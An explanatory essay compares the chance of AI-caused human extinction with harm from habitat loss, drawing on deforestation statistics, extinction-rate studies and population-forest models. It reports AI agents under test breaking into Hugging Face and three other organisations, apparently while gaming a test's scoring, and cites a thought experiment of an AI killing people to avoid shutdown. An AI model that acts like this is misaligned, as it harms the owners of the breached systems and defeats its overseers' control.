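# Sudden extinction from machines or gradual harm from habitat loss: which is more likely, and how people rank them

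## What the question compares

Habitat loss is the destruction or fragmentation of the places where wild species live, and people cause it mostly through farming, logging and building. Some philosophers and computer scientists think that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, usually through a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) recounts that the novelist Samuel Butler wrote about machines dominating humanity in 1863, and that the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener gave their own warnings in 1950 and 1960.

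People sometimes ask whether sudden extinction from machines or gradual harm from habitat loss is more likely. On a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), the probability of gradual harm from habitat loss is very close to 1, because it is happening now. The world has lost about 10.9 million hectares (109,000 square kilometres) of forest a year over the past decade, according to a UN News (2025) report on the latest assessment from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

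Machine-caused human extinction has never happened, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Any probability for it rests on argument, and the arguments conflict. One catalogue of them, *Why They Disagree* (2025), has 143 entries on existential risk from AI. The sceptical entries include the claims that AI progress is too narrow and gradual to end in a sudden takeover, and that physical limits would slow any self-improving system.

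The question as worded is easy to answer only because it compares a fairly mild outcome with the worst one possible. If it asked which danger is more likely to kill every human, the near-certainty about habitat loss would help much less, because people have survived a long period of shrinking forests. The answer depends on the outcome, and the word "extinction" makes it easy to lose track of which outcome is meant.

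### Two meanings of extinction

IPBES, the intergovernmental science body on biodiversity, defines a species as extinct when all its individuals have died. It also uses "local extinction" for the loss of one population and "regional extinction" for the loss of a species from a country, continent or ocean. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines human extinction in the same way as IPBES defines species extinction, as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. The word "extinction" becomes confusing when a writer doesn't name the species.

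The word "extinction" can change meaning partway through the sentence "Clearing forests is already causing extinction, so it is a more likely cause of extinction than machines are." It first means the loss of frogs, birds and trees, but most readers will take the second use, in the comparison with machines, to mean the loss of humans. Nothing in the sentence justifies the change. Someone who accepts the first half, for which there is good evidence, may accept the second without noticing that it is a separate claim.

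The argument needs a further premise, that people depend on other species so heavily that losing them would kill people too. Dirzo, Ceballos and Ehrlich (2022) state it openly in *Circling the drain*. They list what living things do for people, such as pollinating crops, making soil fertile and shielding coasts from storms. They argue that humanity could not survive without biodiversity, and conclude that its destruction "could even threaten the persistence of humanity". This is a real argument that does not rely on the double meaning. Its weak point is that humanity might still survive with less biodiversity, even if it could not survive with none.

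Kareiva and Carranza (2018), in *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse*, question whether species loss would end civilisation. They grant that it would if every species vanished, but nobody forecasts that. They consider the loss of half the world's species tragic and plausible, but cannot find a mechanism by which it would end civilisation if the number of species in each place stayed about the same, as it often does when new species replace lost ones. Lyon, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Life on New Earth*, likewise call the step from biodiversity loss to the disintegration of societies "not an obvious conclusion".

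So far, the extinction of other species has not led to human extinction. *Ranking threats to biodiversity and why it doesn't matter* (Bellard, Marino and Courchamp, 2022) reports more than 900 documented species extinctions since 1500, and over the same period the human population has grown to more than eight billion. Future losses could still be worse for people than past ones.

### A ladder of severity

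Between a cleared hillside and the death of everyone lie several outcomes that researchers treat separately.

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Local harm | Deaths, lost livelihoods or lost species in one place or region |
| Global catastrophe | A worldwide disaster short of human extinction |
| Collapse of civilisation | A steep decline in the capacity of societies to provide food, housing and security |
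| Existential catastrophe | Human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects |
| Human extinction | The death of every human |

"Global catastrophe" is the loosest of these terms. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed a threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation, which reports on such risks, uses the death of 10% of the world's population. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) require a loss of 25% and severe disruption of critical systems such as food, and call a 10% loss "global decimation". They admit that the cut-offs are partly arbitrary. With eight billion people alive, 25% is two billion deaths, 200 times the number in Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold. Two researchers can therefore disagree about the probability of a global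 catastrophe simply because they define the term differently.

The order of the ladder also depends on more than the number of deaths. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that a definition based only on human extinction would miss some cases that matter to people who study these risks. One is what Sienicki and Sienicki call permanent human disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to get it back. They might still live in material comfort. That outcome could kill nobody and still rank above a war that kills two billion people, if the survivors of the war recover.

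Ranking outcomes by permanence is difficult because calling something an existential catastrophe requires saying what humanity's prospects were and what would count as ruining them. Kemp and colleagues find the usual definition "deeply ambiguous" for this reason and prefer to work with population losses and extinction. Extinction is easier to define, although some forecasting studies also count a fall in world population below 5,000 people as extinction.

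Every human extinction is an existential catastrophe, but the reverse does not hold. For the same cause and the same period, this gives

P(human extinction) ≤ P(existential catastrophe).

If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, their estimate for extinction from AI could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. So it would be a mistake to compare the 10% with someone else's estimate of the chance that habitat loss will kill every human.

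Evidence for a less severe outcome is also not evidence for a more severe one. Sienicki and Sienicki argue, in the case of AI, that people live in so many places and circumstances that some could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who argues that AI or habitat loss will end humanity has to explain why every attempt to intervene, adapt or survive would fail. Kareiva and Carranza found it unclear how converting too much wild land to farmland could cause a crisis of that size, except through the loss of species.

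### Cause and speed

The question joins machines to suddenness and habitat loss to slowness. Either danger could, at least in theory, take the other form.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, catastrophe comes as an abrupt, large-scale event. The standard example is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which might kill people to stop them from switching it off. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken societies until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a related process in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state.

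Environmental damage could also happen quickly. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) reports warnings that crossing several thresholds in the Earth system could lead to the rapid collapse of most ecosystems. Kemp and colleagues describe simulations in which banks of low cloud break up abruptly at high carbon dioxide concentrations and add about 8 °C of warming, though they consider such effects largely speculative. For the Earth's climate, a "rapid" change can take decades, which is slower than most stories of an AI takeover.

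| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine-caused** | A highly capable AI system kills people to prevent them from shutting it down | AI systems take over work and decisions until people no longer control their own institutions |
| **Environmental** | Several thresholds give way and most ecosystems collapse rapidly | Farmers and loggers clear forest year after year, and the species that lived there die out |

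The question usually compares the sudden machine-caused case with the gradual environmental one, leaving out the gradual machine-caused case and the sudden environmental one. The two cases it compares differ in cause, speed and severity, since the machines kill everyone while habitat loss only does harm. If someone says the machine case worries them more, it is hard to tell whether the reason is the machines, the suddenness or the death toll.

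Definitions can exclude slow disasters before anyone has estimated their probability. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who reserves "existential catastrophe" for a single decisive event and excludes a combination of events whose total effect is bad. By that definition, a long decline of forests and soils would hardly qualify, however badly it ended. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues instead that existential outcomes may also arise from interacting social, cultural and natural processes, many of which would seem too minor to deserve attention on their own.

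A sensible objection to predictions of slow disaster, whether from AI or environmental damage, is that people would have time to react. That time lowers the probability of the worst outcomes only if people use it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual AI scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that nobody in them organises serious resistance. Lyon and colleagues make a comparable case about the environment, pointing to people's long record of adapting to deserts, high mountains and arctic tundra. But they concede that today's unprecedented capacity to respond is not leading to effective action.

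### Habitat loss, deforestation and climate change

Deforestation is one part of habitat loss. The FAO defines deforestation as the conversion of forest to another land use, or a reduction of tree cover to below 10% that lasts ten years or more. A forest that loggers have thinned to 15% cover is therefore degraded but not deforested, even if many of its animals have gone. Draining a marsh or ploughing up a grassland also destroys habitat, but is not deforestation. Gross figures for forest loss count all clearing, while net figures subtract regrowth and planting. The 10.9 million hectares a year is a gross figure.

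Farming is the largest cause of land-use change, according to the UN Environment Programme's global assessment GEO-6. Climate change is the long-term shift in temperature and weather that now results mainly from burning coal, oil and gas. Land-use change and climate change worsen each other, since burning a forest releases carbon dioxide, and drought and fire in a warmer climate destroy more forest. But IPBES's glossary entry on drivers lists them as separate direct causes of change in nature.

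Some surveys that rank threats to humanity list "climate change" but not habitat loss. Using the climate answers as a substitute misrepresents how people rank habitat loss, and the direction of the error depends on whose extinction the question is about.

Survey answers about climate change probably understate the danger that habitat loss poses to other species. *In the post-COVID-19 era, is the illegal wildlife trade the most serious form of trafficking?* ranks habitat loss first among the global causes of biodiversity loss, ahead of climate change, although Bellard and colleagues warn that such rankings are of little use to conservation and may mislead policymakers. The same answers may well overstate the danger that habitat loss poses to human survival. Kareiva and Carranza reviewed the nine "planetary boundaries", limits on human pressure that other scientists had proposed as safe for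 civilisation. They judged that land conversion and biodiversity loss are unlikely to pose an existential risk, but that climate change does pose one because it reinforces itself and directly affects supplies of food and water.

It is also unclear what respondents mean when they choose "climate change". *Free word association analysis of German laypeople's perception of biodiversity* reports that people given the phrase "biodiversity loss" most often associated it with "species loss" and "climate change". The researchers suspect that many participants substituted climate change for a problem they knew less well. On that evidence, some people who choose "climate change" in a survey of threats are probably also worried about forests and wildlife.

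Yet people can distinguish habitat loss from climate change when a questionnaire lists them separately. *Perceptions of biodiversity loss among future decision-makers in 37 countries* groups respondents by how they rated several causes of biodiversity loss, including these two. One group rated every cause as highly influential except climate change. Another rated climate change slightly above habitat loss. A survey with a single environmental entry cannot detect such differences, so its results are better evidence of general environmental worry than of worry about habitat loss.

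### Where the numbers come from

When an outcome has no track record, researchers often use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities. They usually report the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are ranked. A few extreme answers hardly change it. Any such estimate also needs a time period, since an event is at least as likely to happen by 2100 as by 2050.

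Kasirzadeh separates four uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of that event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the size of its consequences. People who call AI a greater risk than habitat loss may have the last meaning in mind. For example, a hypothetical one-in-a-thousand chance of eight billion deaths means eight million expected deaths, more than a disaster that is certain to kill one million. Someone who reasons this way can rank AI first and still think that extinction from AI is very unlikely.

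## Recorded harm from habitat loss and from AI systems

Habitat loss has a long written record, because governments measure their forests and biologists keep lists of extinct species. The record of harm from AI covers only a few years and consists mostly of incidents that companies have disclosed.

### Forest area

Forests cover 4.14 billion hectares, or 32% of the world's land, according to UN-REDD's *Global deforestation slows, but forests remain under pressure, FAO report shows* (2025). Its figures come from the FAO's Global Forest Resources Assessment 2025. The table shows average yearly change, in millions of hectares.

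| Period | Deforestation (gross) | New forest | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 17.6 | 6.9 | 10.7 |
| 2000–2015 | 13.6 | 9.88 | 3.7 |
| 2015–2025 | 10.9 | 6.78 | 4.12 |

New forest includes both planted trees and trees that spread naturally onto open land. (Two entries in the table come from subtraction, the new forest of the 1990s and the net loss of 2000–2015.)

Deforestation has slowed in each period. Net forest loss fell steeply after the 1990s but was slightly higher in 2015–2025 than in 2000–2015, because the growth of new forest slowed by more than clearing did. Our World in Data's *Track how forests are changing around the world* puts net loss at about 5 million hectares a year for 2020–2025 and attributes the increase mainly to Brazil.

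Gross forest loss is a better measure of habitat loss than net forest loss, because in the net figure a hectare of new pine plantation cancels out a hectare of cleared rainforest, though most of the rainforest's animals could not live among the pines. The new forest may also be on another continent. Dwyer (2025), in *UN report*, notes that over the past decade Russia gained 942,000 hectares of forest a year while Brazil lost 2.9 million a year. Planted forests have expanded in every region since 1990, but naturally regenerating forests have shrunk by 324 million hectares.

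Since 1990 people have cleared about 489 million hectares of forest, equal to about 12% of the forest standing today. Of the cleared area, 88% was in the tropics. Clearing is likely to continue. More than 100 countries pledged in 2021 to halt and reverse deforestation by 2030, but according to a report by civil society groups that Dwyer cites, deforestation in 2024 was 63% above the level needed to stay on track.

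These figures depend on what governments report. The FAO collects data from officially nominated correspondents in 197 countries and areas. About 30 experts check the reports, and each country's head of forestry is then asked to clear them for publication. The FAO made desk studies for 42 places that sent nothing, which together hold only 1.6% of the world's forest. Countries can revise their old figures when they get better data, so the FAO warns against comparing one edition of the assessment with another. The trends in the table avoid that problem because they all come from the 2025 edition.

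### Species threatened and species lost

IPBES estimated in 2019 that around a million animal and plant species were threatened with extinction. It ranked changes in land and sea use first among the direct causes of damage to nature. Far fewer species are known to have died out than are threatened.

Counts of extinct species vary even for vertebrates, the best-studied animals. Dirzo and colleagues give 338 recorded extinctions since 1500, while *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* gives about 543 since 1900 alone. Much of the gap probably comes from differing definitions of extinction. Dirzo and colleagues' own figure rises to 667 under a looser definition that includes species surviving only in captivity.

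A count of extinctions means little without some idea of how many would have happened anyway. Biologists therefore compare it with a background rate, which they estimate from periods before people had much influence. *Vertebrates on the brink* uses a rate of 2 extinctions per 10,000 species per century. For the 29,400 vertebrate species in the study, over the 150 years from 1900 to 2050, that gives

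29,400 × (2 / 10,000) × 1.5 ≈ 9 expected extinctions.

The study also includes a thought experiment in which every species now on the brink of extinction is gone by 2050, which would bring the total to 1,058, or 117 times the background rate. That assumption could easily prove too pessimistic, but even if no more vertebrates died out before 2050, the 543 already lost would be about 60 times the expected number. The Royal Society's *What is the scale of biodiversity loss?* gives a similar range for species generally, putting recent extinction rates at tens to hundreds of times those of pre-human times.

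The biologists Wiens and Saban object to such comparisons. Rates can look much faster when researchers measure them over a short time, so comparing a few centuries of records with millions of years of fossils may exaggerate the difference. They prefer to compare the share of species lost. Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?* reports that at least 75% of species vanished in the five known mass extinctions. Recorded losses since 1500 are far below that.

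### Estimating extinctions from lost habitat

Nobody has examined most of the world's species closely enough to know whether they are still there. Researchers have therefore tried to calculate extinctions from the amount of habitat that people have destroyed. The usual method starts from the species-area relationship, the observation that larger areas contain more species. *Improving extinction projections across scales and habitats using the countryside species-area relationship* gives the standard formula. If people convert an area *a* out of an original habitat *A*, the predicted fraction of species lost is

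1 − ((A − a) / A)^z,

where *z* measures how quickly the number of species grows with area. If *z* is 0.25, for example, destroying half of a habitat eliminates about 16% of its species, and destroying 90% eliminates about 44%. The first hectares cleared cost relatively few species and the last ones cost many.

*Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (2011) reports that these predictions almost always far exceed observed extinctions. Takashina and Kusumoto (2026), in *Species Extinction Curves Under Emergent Spatiotemporal Land‐Use Processes*, describe the assumption behind the overestimate. Their version of the species-area method counts a species as extinct as soon as clearing touches any part of its range. A frog that lives in two valleys would be counted as extinct once farmers had cleared part of one.

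An alternative method, the endemics-area relationship, counts a species as extinct only when people have converted its whole range. This can underestimate extinctions, because a small remaining patch of habitat may not support a population. The true number probably lies between the two estimates, which can be far apart.

Recorded extinctions may also fall short of predictions because extinctions take time. Some species persist for decades in a damaged habitat before the last individuals die. Ecologists call these delayed losses an extinction debt. In *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups*, Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues (2016) combined data from many places to see how long the delay lasts. They measured it by the debt's half-life, the time until half of the expected extinctions have happened. For mammals, birds, reptiles and plants, the half-life grew roughly with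 the square root of the average number of individuals per species before the habitat loss, so four times as many individuals per species would make the half-life about twice as long.

If few extinctions are recorded after heavy clearing, the formula may have predicted too many, or some of the surviving species may already be doomed. Counting extinctions today can't show which explanation is right, but the longer those species survive, the weaker the case for a large extinction debt.

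Takashina and Kusumoto's own model gives another reason to be cautious when few extinctions have been recorded. They simulated farmland and towns spreading across a landscape and recorded when each species lost its entire range. When development began in many scattered places, as it usually does in reality, fewer species disappeared early on than when it spread from one place, but losses then rose more sharply. Because the simulated ranges were circular and randomly placed, the result shows how extinctions could be delayed but not how many to expect. In the same simulations, protecting land earlier prevented more extinctions.

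### Whether extinctions have slowed

Kristen Saban and John Wiens examined 912 plant and animal species recorded as having died out over the past 500 years. Stolte (2025), in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, reports that extinctions of plants, land vertebrates and arthropods (the group that includes insects and spiders) peaked about a century ago and have declined since. This contradicts the common claim, also made by the Royal Society, that extinctions are accelerating.

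Wiens and Saban had already tested that claim on genera, which are groups of closely related species. In 2023, Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich, who also co-wrote *Circling the drain*, had argued that genera of land vertebrates were disappearing at a rapidly accelerating rate, and that this was "destroying the conditions that make human life possible". In *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (2025), Wiens and Saban extended the search to all plants and animals. They found 102 extinct genera, or 0.45% of those that specialists had assessed for the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) catalogue of threatened and extinct species. About three quarters of the extinct genera had lived only on islands.

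The two sides disagree partly because they count losses over different periods. Ceballos and Ehrlich counted lost genera by century, which shows a rise from the 1500s to the 1900s that looks like acceleration. They also added up the losses so far, a total that can only rise. A count by decade shows that losses were highest in the 1870s, the 1890s and the 1900s, and that the rate then fell. The count by decade is better evidence about whether the rate is still increasing.

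The slowdown has several possible explanations. Wiens and Saban credit conservation for part of it, at least among birds and mammals. Many of the most vulnerable genera may also have already gone extinct, leaving hardier ones. Some of the slowdown could simply reflect late reporting, because specialists often wait years before declaring an extinction, but such delays are unlikely to explain a slowdown that has lasted a century.

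A more serious problem is how little anyone knows about insects, which make up about half of known species. IUCN specialists had assessed only 2,532 of 89,311 insect genera. If the rest have died out at the same rate, the list is missing about 139 extinct insect genera, more than the 102 extinct genera of all kinds it includes. Wiens and Saban think the real number is probably lower, because the IUCN seems to have sought out extinct insects to assess. They also could not count species that vanished before scientists described them. The evidence for a slowdown is strong for birds and mammals but much weaker for insects.

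It is also difficult to say what fraction of all life these losses represent, because estimates of the number of species on Earth range from two million to three trillion, according to Discover Magazine. Counts of extinct species can also be too high, since people sometimes find species they had presumed extinct. The Lord Howe stick insect, for example, was rediscovered in 2001 after nearly a century.

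For a comparison with AI, the causes of past extinctions matter more than their timing. Most recorded extinctions were on islands where people had brought rats, pigs, goats and other invasive species. Saban and Wiens found that most threatened species today live on the mainland and face habitat destruction, and concluded that past extinctions are weak predictors of present risk. The slowdown in extinctions is therefore poor evidence that habitat loss has become less dangerous, because habitat loss did not cause most of the earlier extinctions. For the same reason, counting every extinction since 1500 would overstate how many species habitat loss has eliminated so far.

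Extinction is also a late sign of harm. A bird can vanish from nine out of ten countries and still not be listed as extinct. Dirzo and colleagues think that the emphasis on extinct species makes the crisis look slow and that the loss of populations is the greater threat. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) similarly notes, in discussing Saban and Wiens's results, that wildlife is becoming less abundant and that different places increasingly contain the same species. Both points are consistent with the finding that extinctions have slowed. Saban told Stolte that biodiversity loss is a huge problem whose full effects may not have appeared yet.

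### Harm to people

Habitat loss is recorded in hectares and species, which don't measure human suffering. To count the people it has harmed, researchers have to link clearing in a particular place to a failed harvest, a flood or an illness, and then estimate what would have happened if the forest had been left standing.

Clearing a forest is likely to harm the people who live near it. UN-REDD notes that forests support food supplies and local livelihoods, help regulate the water cycle, and can reduce damage from droughts, floods and landslides. People nearby may lose several of these benefits at once.

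Some of the harm reaches people far away, because when forests store less carbon, there is more in the atmosphere, which adds to warming everywhere. Dwyer describes 2022 research that found deforestation makes tropical regions hotter and drier, and that the remaining forest then stores less carbon, especially in the Amazon and the Congo Basin. This effect does not yet stand out in global totals. The world's forests held 716 billion tonnes of carbon in 1990 and 706 billion in 2000. The total has since recovered to 714 billion, mainly because forests grew in Asia and Europe. Forests in South America, Africa and Central America hold less carbon than they did in 1990.

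All of this is local harm on the ladder of severity, spread over a great many places.

### Intrusions by AI agents

The most relevant recorded incidents involve AI agents, which can carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly.

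The harm in these cases was unauthorised access to other people's computers, which is serious for the organisations concerned but far from a global catastrophe. The incidents show that agents can act outside the limits of a test, against real targets, while pursuing a goal that nobody intended as an attack. Concluding that a system could kill everyone, and would do so, requires a separate argument.

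### What a record can prove

A record of harm is excellent evidence that the harm occurs. Habitat loss has such a record, and the remaining doubts are about how much damage it does, how quickly, and to whom. An empty record is harder to interpret, and its strength as evidence depends partly on how long a period it covers.

Suppose that a technology has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe every year, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of getting through *n* years without one is

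(1 − p)^n.

After 100 quiet years, the annual risk *p* is unlikely to be much above 3%, because a higher risk would leave less than a 5% chance of such a long quiet run. After three quiet years, the same reasoning rules out only values above about 63%. Three years of experience therefore can't show that the risk from a new technology is small, but this doesn't mean the risk is anywhere near 63%.

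Even this calculation overstates what a short record can show, because it assumes that the risk stays constant. An AI system that can break into a company's network is more dangerous than one that can only write a poem, so years of safety with weaker systems are little evidence that stronger ones are safe. But a short record without catastrophe is not evidence that one is coming, so the question remains open to other kinds of evidence.

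Human extinction from any cause is also hard to assess from the historical record, because nobody would be here to look if it had happened. Anyone who checks the record will find that humanity has survived, whether the danger over the centuries was tiny or large, so survival alone doesn't show which it was.

This problem applies only to outcomes that leave no observers. A disaster that killed a quarter of the world's people would leave billions of witnesses, so the fact that deforestation has never caused one is evidence that past clearing was not dangerous enough to do so. That evidence is much stronger than any available for AI, because people have been cutting down forests for thousands of years. It applies to future clearing only as far as the future resembles the past, and the causes of harm can change quickly, as Saban and Wiens's work on extinct species shows.

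## Whether habitat loss could end civilisation or humanity

Researchers use mathematical models to estimate what would happen if people kept clearing forest for another century. Bologna and Aquino (2020) present one of the bleakest in *Deforestation and world population sustainability*. They conclude that civilisation has less than a 10% chance of avoiding a catastrophic collapse, even on their most optimistic assumptions.

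### A model of people and forests

The core of the model is a pair of equations, one for the world's population, *N*, and one for the area of forest, *R*:

dN/dt = rN × (1 − N / (βR))

dR/dt = r′R × (1 − R / R_c) − a₀NR

In the first equation, each square kilometre of forest can support β people, which sets a population ceiling of βR. The population grows at nearly the rate *r* when it is far below the ceiling, grows more slowly as it gets closer, and shrinks if it is above. The second equation is regrowth minus clearing. Regrowth stops when the forest is back to its original area, *R_c*. Clearing increases with the number of people and the amount of forest left.

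| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r | Population growth rate with plenty of forest | 1% a year |
| r′ | Forest regrowth rate | 0.1% a year |
| R_c | Forest area before civilisation | 60 million km² |
| a₀ | Fraction of the forest that each person clears in a year | 10⁻¹² |
| β | People supported by each km² of forest | 170 or 700 |

Bologna and Aquino calculated β in two ways. Dividing 10 billion, an estimate of the most people the Earth can support, by the original forest area gives about 170. Fitting the first equation to recorded population growth gives between 700 and 900. They consider 170 the more realistic value.

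The model starts in 2000 with 6 billion people and 40 million square kilometres of forest. As people clear the forest, the maximum sustainable population falls until it meets the rising actual population, which then declines quickly. Bologna and Aquino call this population peak the "no-return point". It comes in 2022 if β is 170 and in 2130 if β is 700.

The only way to escape collapse in the model is through technology. Bologna and Aquino measure the level of technology, *T*, by how much energy people use, and let it grow in fits and starts:

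dT/dt = αTξ(t)

Here ξ(t) is a random switch that is 1 when the economy is growing and 0 when it is at a standstill. In the simulations, periods of growth last four years on average and standstills last one, roughly in line with American business cycles. The growth rate α is 0.345 a year, which doubles energy use every two years. They borrowed this rate from Moore's law, an observation about the number of components on a computer chip, and admit it is rather optimistic.

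A simulated civilisation succeeds if it uses as much energy as the Sun gives off, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, before its population peaks. People now use about 10¹³ watts, so consumption would have to grow about 40 trillion-fold. Bologna and Aquino assume that a civilisation this powerful could spread through the solar system or find some other substitute for forests, though their model doesn't specify how. They ran 10,000 random histories at a time and counted the successes.

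Even with no standstills, energy use that doubled every two years would take about 91 years to reach the target. With β at 170, only 22 years are available, so energy use would have to more than quadruple every year to give any chance of success. The "less than 10%" figure comes from the optimistic version, with β at 700.

### Testing the model

The pessimistic version put the point of no return in 2022, so it can now be checked against what happened. Its population ceiling in 2000 was 170 × 40 million, or 6.8 billion. With 6 billion people alive, the first equation predicts growth of

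0.01 × 6 billion × (1 − 6 / 6.8) ≈ 7 million people a year.

The real population grew more than ten times as fast as the model's. Bologna and Aquino put the population at 7.5 billion when they wrote, which was already above the ceiling and means an average increase of at least 75 million a year since 2000. Growth in the model starts at 7 million a year and then slows, so the modelled population would still have been below 6.2 billion in 2022. The real population has passed eight billion and is still growing.

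With β at 700, the ceiling in 2000 is 28 billion and the predicted growth is about 47 million people a year, which is much closer to reality but still too low. Part of the error comes from *r*, because a growth rate of 1% would add only 60 million people a year even without a ceiling.

The model also overstates how fast forest is lost. In its first year, people clear 0.6% of the world's forest, and the net loss after regrowth is about 227,000 square kilometres. The FAO's net figure for 2015–2025 is 41,200 square kilometres a year, or 0.1%. Bologna and Aquino based their rate on a loss of 2.3 million square kilometres between 2000 and 2012. They converted this to a percentage using a forest area of 30 million square kilometres, although they give the current area as almost 40 million. This alone raises the rate by a third.

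The model's trend is also wrong. Each person in the model clears a fixed fraction of the remaining forest, so a growing population clears a larger percentage every year. According to FAO data, deforestation has slowed since the 1990s while the population has grown by billions.

The version with β at 170 still fails at a lower clearing rate, because its ceiling was too low from the start. But if β is 700 and the forest shrinks by a steady 0.1% a year, the first equation gives a population peak of 20 billion about 340 years after 2000. Bologna and Aquino's formula gives an average of 180 years to reach the Sun's output, so most simulated civilisations would probably now succeed. That result is no more believable than the original, since it requires energy use to keep doubling every two years for about a century or more. But it shows how much the "less than 10%" depends on one input that is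 far from the FAO's figure.

The general idea behind the model still holds. If people depend on a resource and keep using it up faster than it grows back, their numbers will eventually fall, and they will suffer well before it runs out. Bologna and Aquino are right that we should expect trouble before the last tree is cut down. But the model cannot show that people depend on forest area in this way, because its first equation assumes it. The equation also leaves out farming, even though people clear forest mostly to grow food.

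Aquino and Bologna (2021), in *Effect of decreasing population growth-rate on deforestation and population sustainability*, later dropped the assumption that *r* stays constant. Population growth has been slowing since the 1960s, so they let *r* decline over time. For values of β below 600, the chance of avoiding collapse stayed very low. At 700 it rose from 10–20% to as much as 95%. (Their abstract gives the decline in *r* as 1.7% a year and the main text as 0.017%. The smaller figure would reduce *r* by less than 2% in a century, which is too little to explain such a large effect.)

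Aquino and Bologna still prefer 170 and describe values above 600 as a remote scenario. They distrust 700 because it comes from a short run of population data. But their follow-up undermines their original conclusion, because of the two values, only 700 roughly fits how the population has grown since 2000, and with falling birth rates it gives a high chance of survival.

Even the collapse in the model is not human extinction. Bologna and Aquino say that the population ends up either at a low steady level or at zero. Setting the rates of change in both equations to zero, with their published values, gives a steady population of about 0.9 billion if β is 170 and about 1 billion if β is 700. A fall from 10 billion people to 1 billion would be one of the worst disasters in history and would probably destroy civilisation as people know it, but it would still leave about as many people as were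 alive in the early nineteenth century.

### Easter Island

Bologna had used the same equations for population and forest in an earlier model of Easter Island (Rapa Nui). Aquino and Bologna defend their low value of β partly by arguing that the same method of estimating it gave results that agreed well with the island's archaeology.

In the traditional story, the islanders, the Rapanui, cut down their trees while their population grew to about 15,000. Famine, war and cannibalism followed in the 1600s, and only 1,500 to 3,000 people were left when Europeans arrived in the 1700s. Writers have often presented this "ecocide" as a warning to the rest of the world.

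A collapse of that size should have left traces in the survivors' DNA. In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024), Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues looked for these traces in the genomes of 15 islanders who had lived after the supposed collapse but probably before the disasters of the 1860s. When a population shrinks, its descendants inherit their genes from fewer ancestors, which changes how genetic variants occur together. The researchers used these patterns to reconstruct the population's size over about 100 generations. The population was smallest about 800 years before the islanders in the study were born, around when Polynesians settled Rapa Nui, and it grew steadily afterwards.

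The researchers also simulated populations that had collapsed in the 1600s and compared their genomes with the real ones. Simulations in which only 10% to 50% of the people survived did not fit, and those with no collapse fit best. The method is better at detecting large changes than at counting people, so a small decline remains possible, but the famous collapse very likely didn't happen.

Moreno-Mayar and colleagues do not dispute that Easter Island lost its trees, although rats that came with the settlers may have been partly responsible. Without wood for large canoes, the islanders eventually gave up long-distance voyages. The population collapsed later, for other reasons. In the 1860s, Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders and smallpox followed, eventually leaving about 110 people.

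If the model reproduces a collapse on Rapa Nui in the 1600s, that is now evidence against the model. The islanders lived on after losing nearly all their forest, so Rapa Nui can no longer serve as the example of deforestation destroying a society. Their survival doesn't show that eight billion people could do the same, because they depend on a much more complicated food system.

### Adding farmland to the model

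A more realistic model has to include the reason people clear land. In *How ecological feedbacks between human population and land cover influence sustainability*, Henderson and Loreau (2018) divide the world's land into natural or semi-natural land, intensive farmland, and land that is degraded or otherwise unproductive. People convert natural land into farmland to feed themselves, but farmland needs natural land nearby for pollinators, clean water and animals that eat pests. If too little natural land is left, farms become less productive and more people die.

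Henderson and Loreau estimate that this happens when natural land falls below about 5 billion hectares, or 40% of the Earth's land, though they say there is no consensus on the threshold. They fitted the model to data from 1960 to 2016 and ran it forward with no change in behaviour. In this run, farmland doubled and natural land shrank by 40% over the next century. The population peaked at 10.8 billion around 2080 and then slowly declined.

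This future is very different from the one in Bologna and Aquino's model, although both pairs assume that people depend on nature and are using too much of it. The difference comes mostly from how they represent that dependence. One weak point in Henderson and Loreau's forecast is that farmland doubles, even though they note that the farmed area has stayed fairly constant for 50 years. If farmers can keep growing more food on the same land, natural land will shrink more slowly. But when Henderson and Loreau ran their model with boosted farming and no protection for natural land, the population rose to a higher peak and then declined.

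Models that hold behaviour constant tend to predict disaster because they leave out how people would respond to it. The engineer Kelly (2013), in *Why a collapse of global civilization will be avoided*, made this objection to the biologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich, who had warned of a global collapse. He pointed to many failed predictions, including Thomas Malthus's about food, William Stanley Jevons's about coal, and Paul Ehrlich's forecast of a population explosion in the 1990s. Kelly argued that people had found new methods or supplies each time. He also expected falling birth rates and less wasted food to ease the pressure on land.

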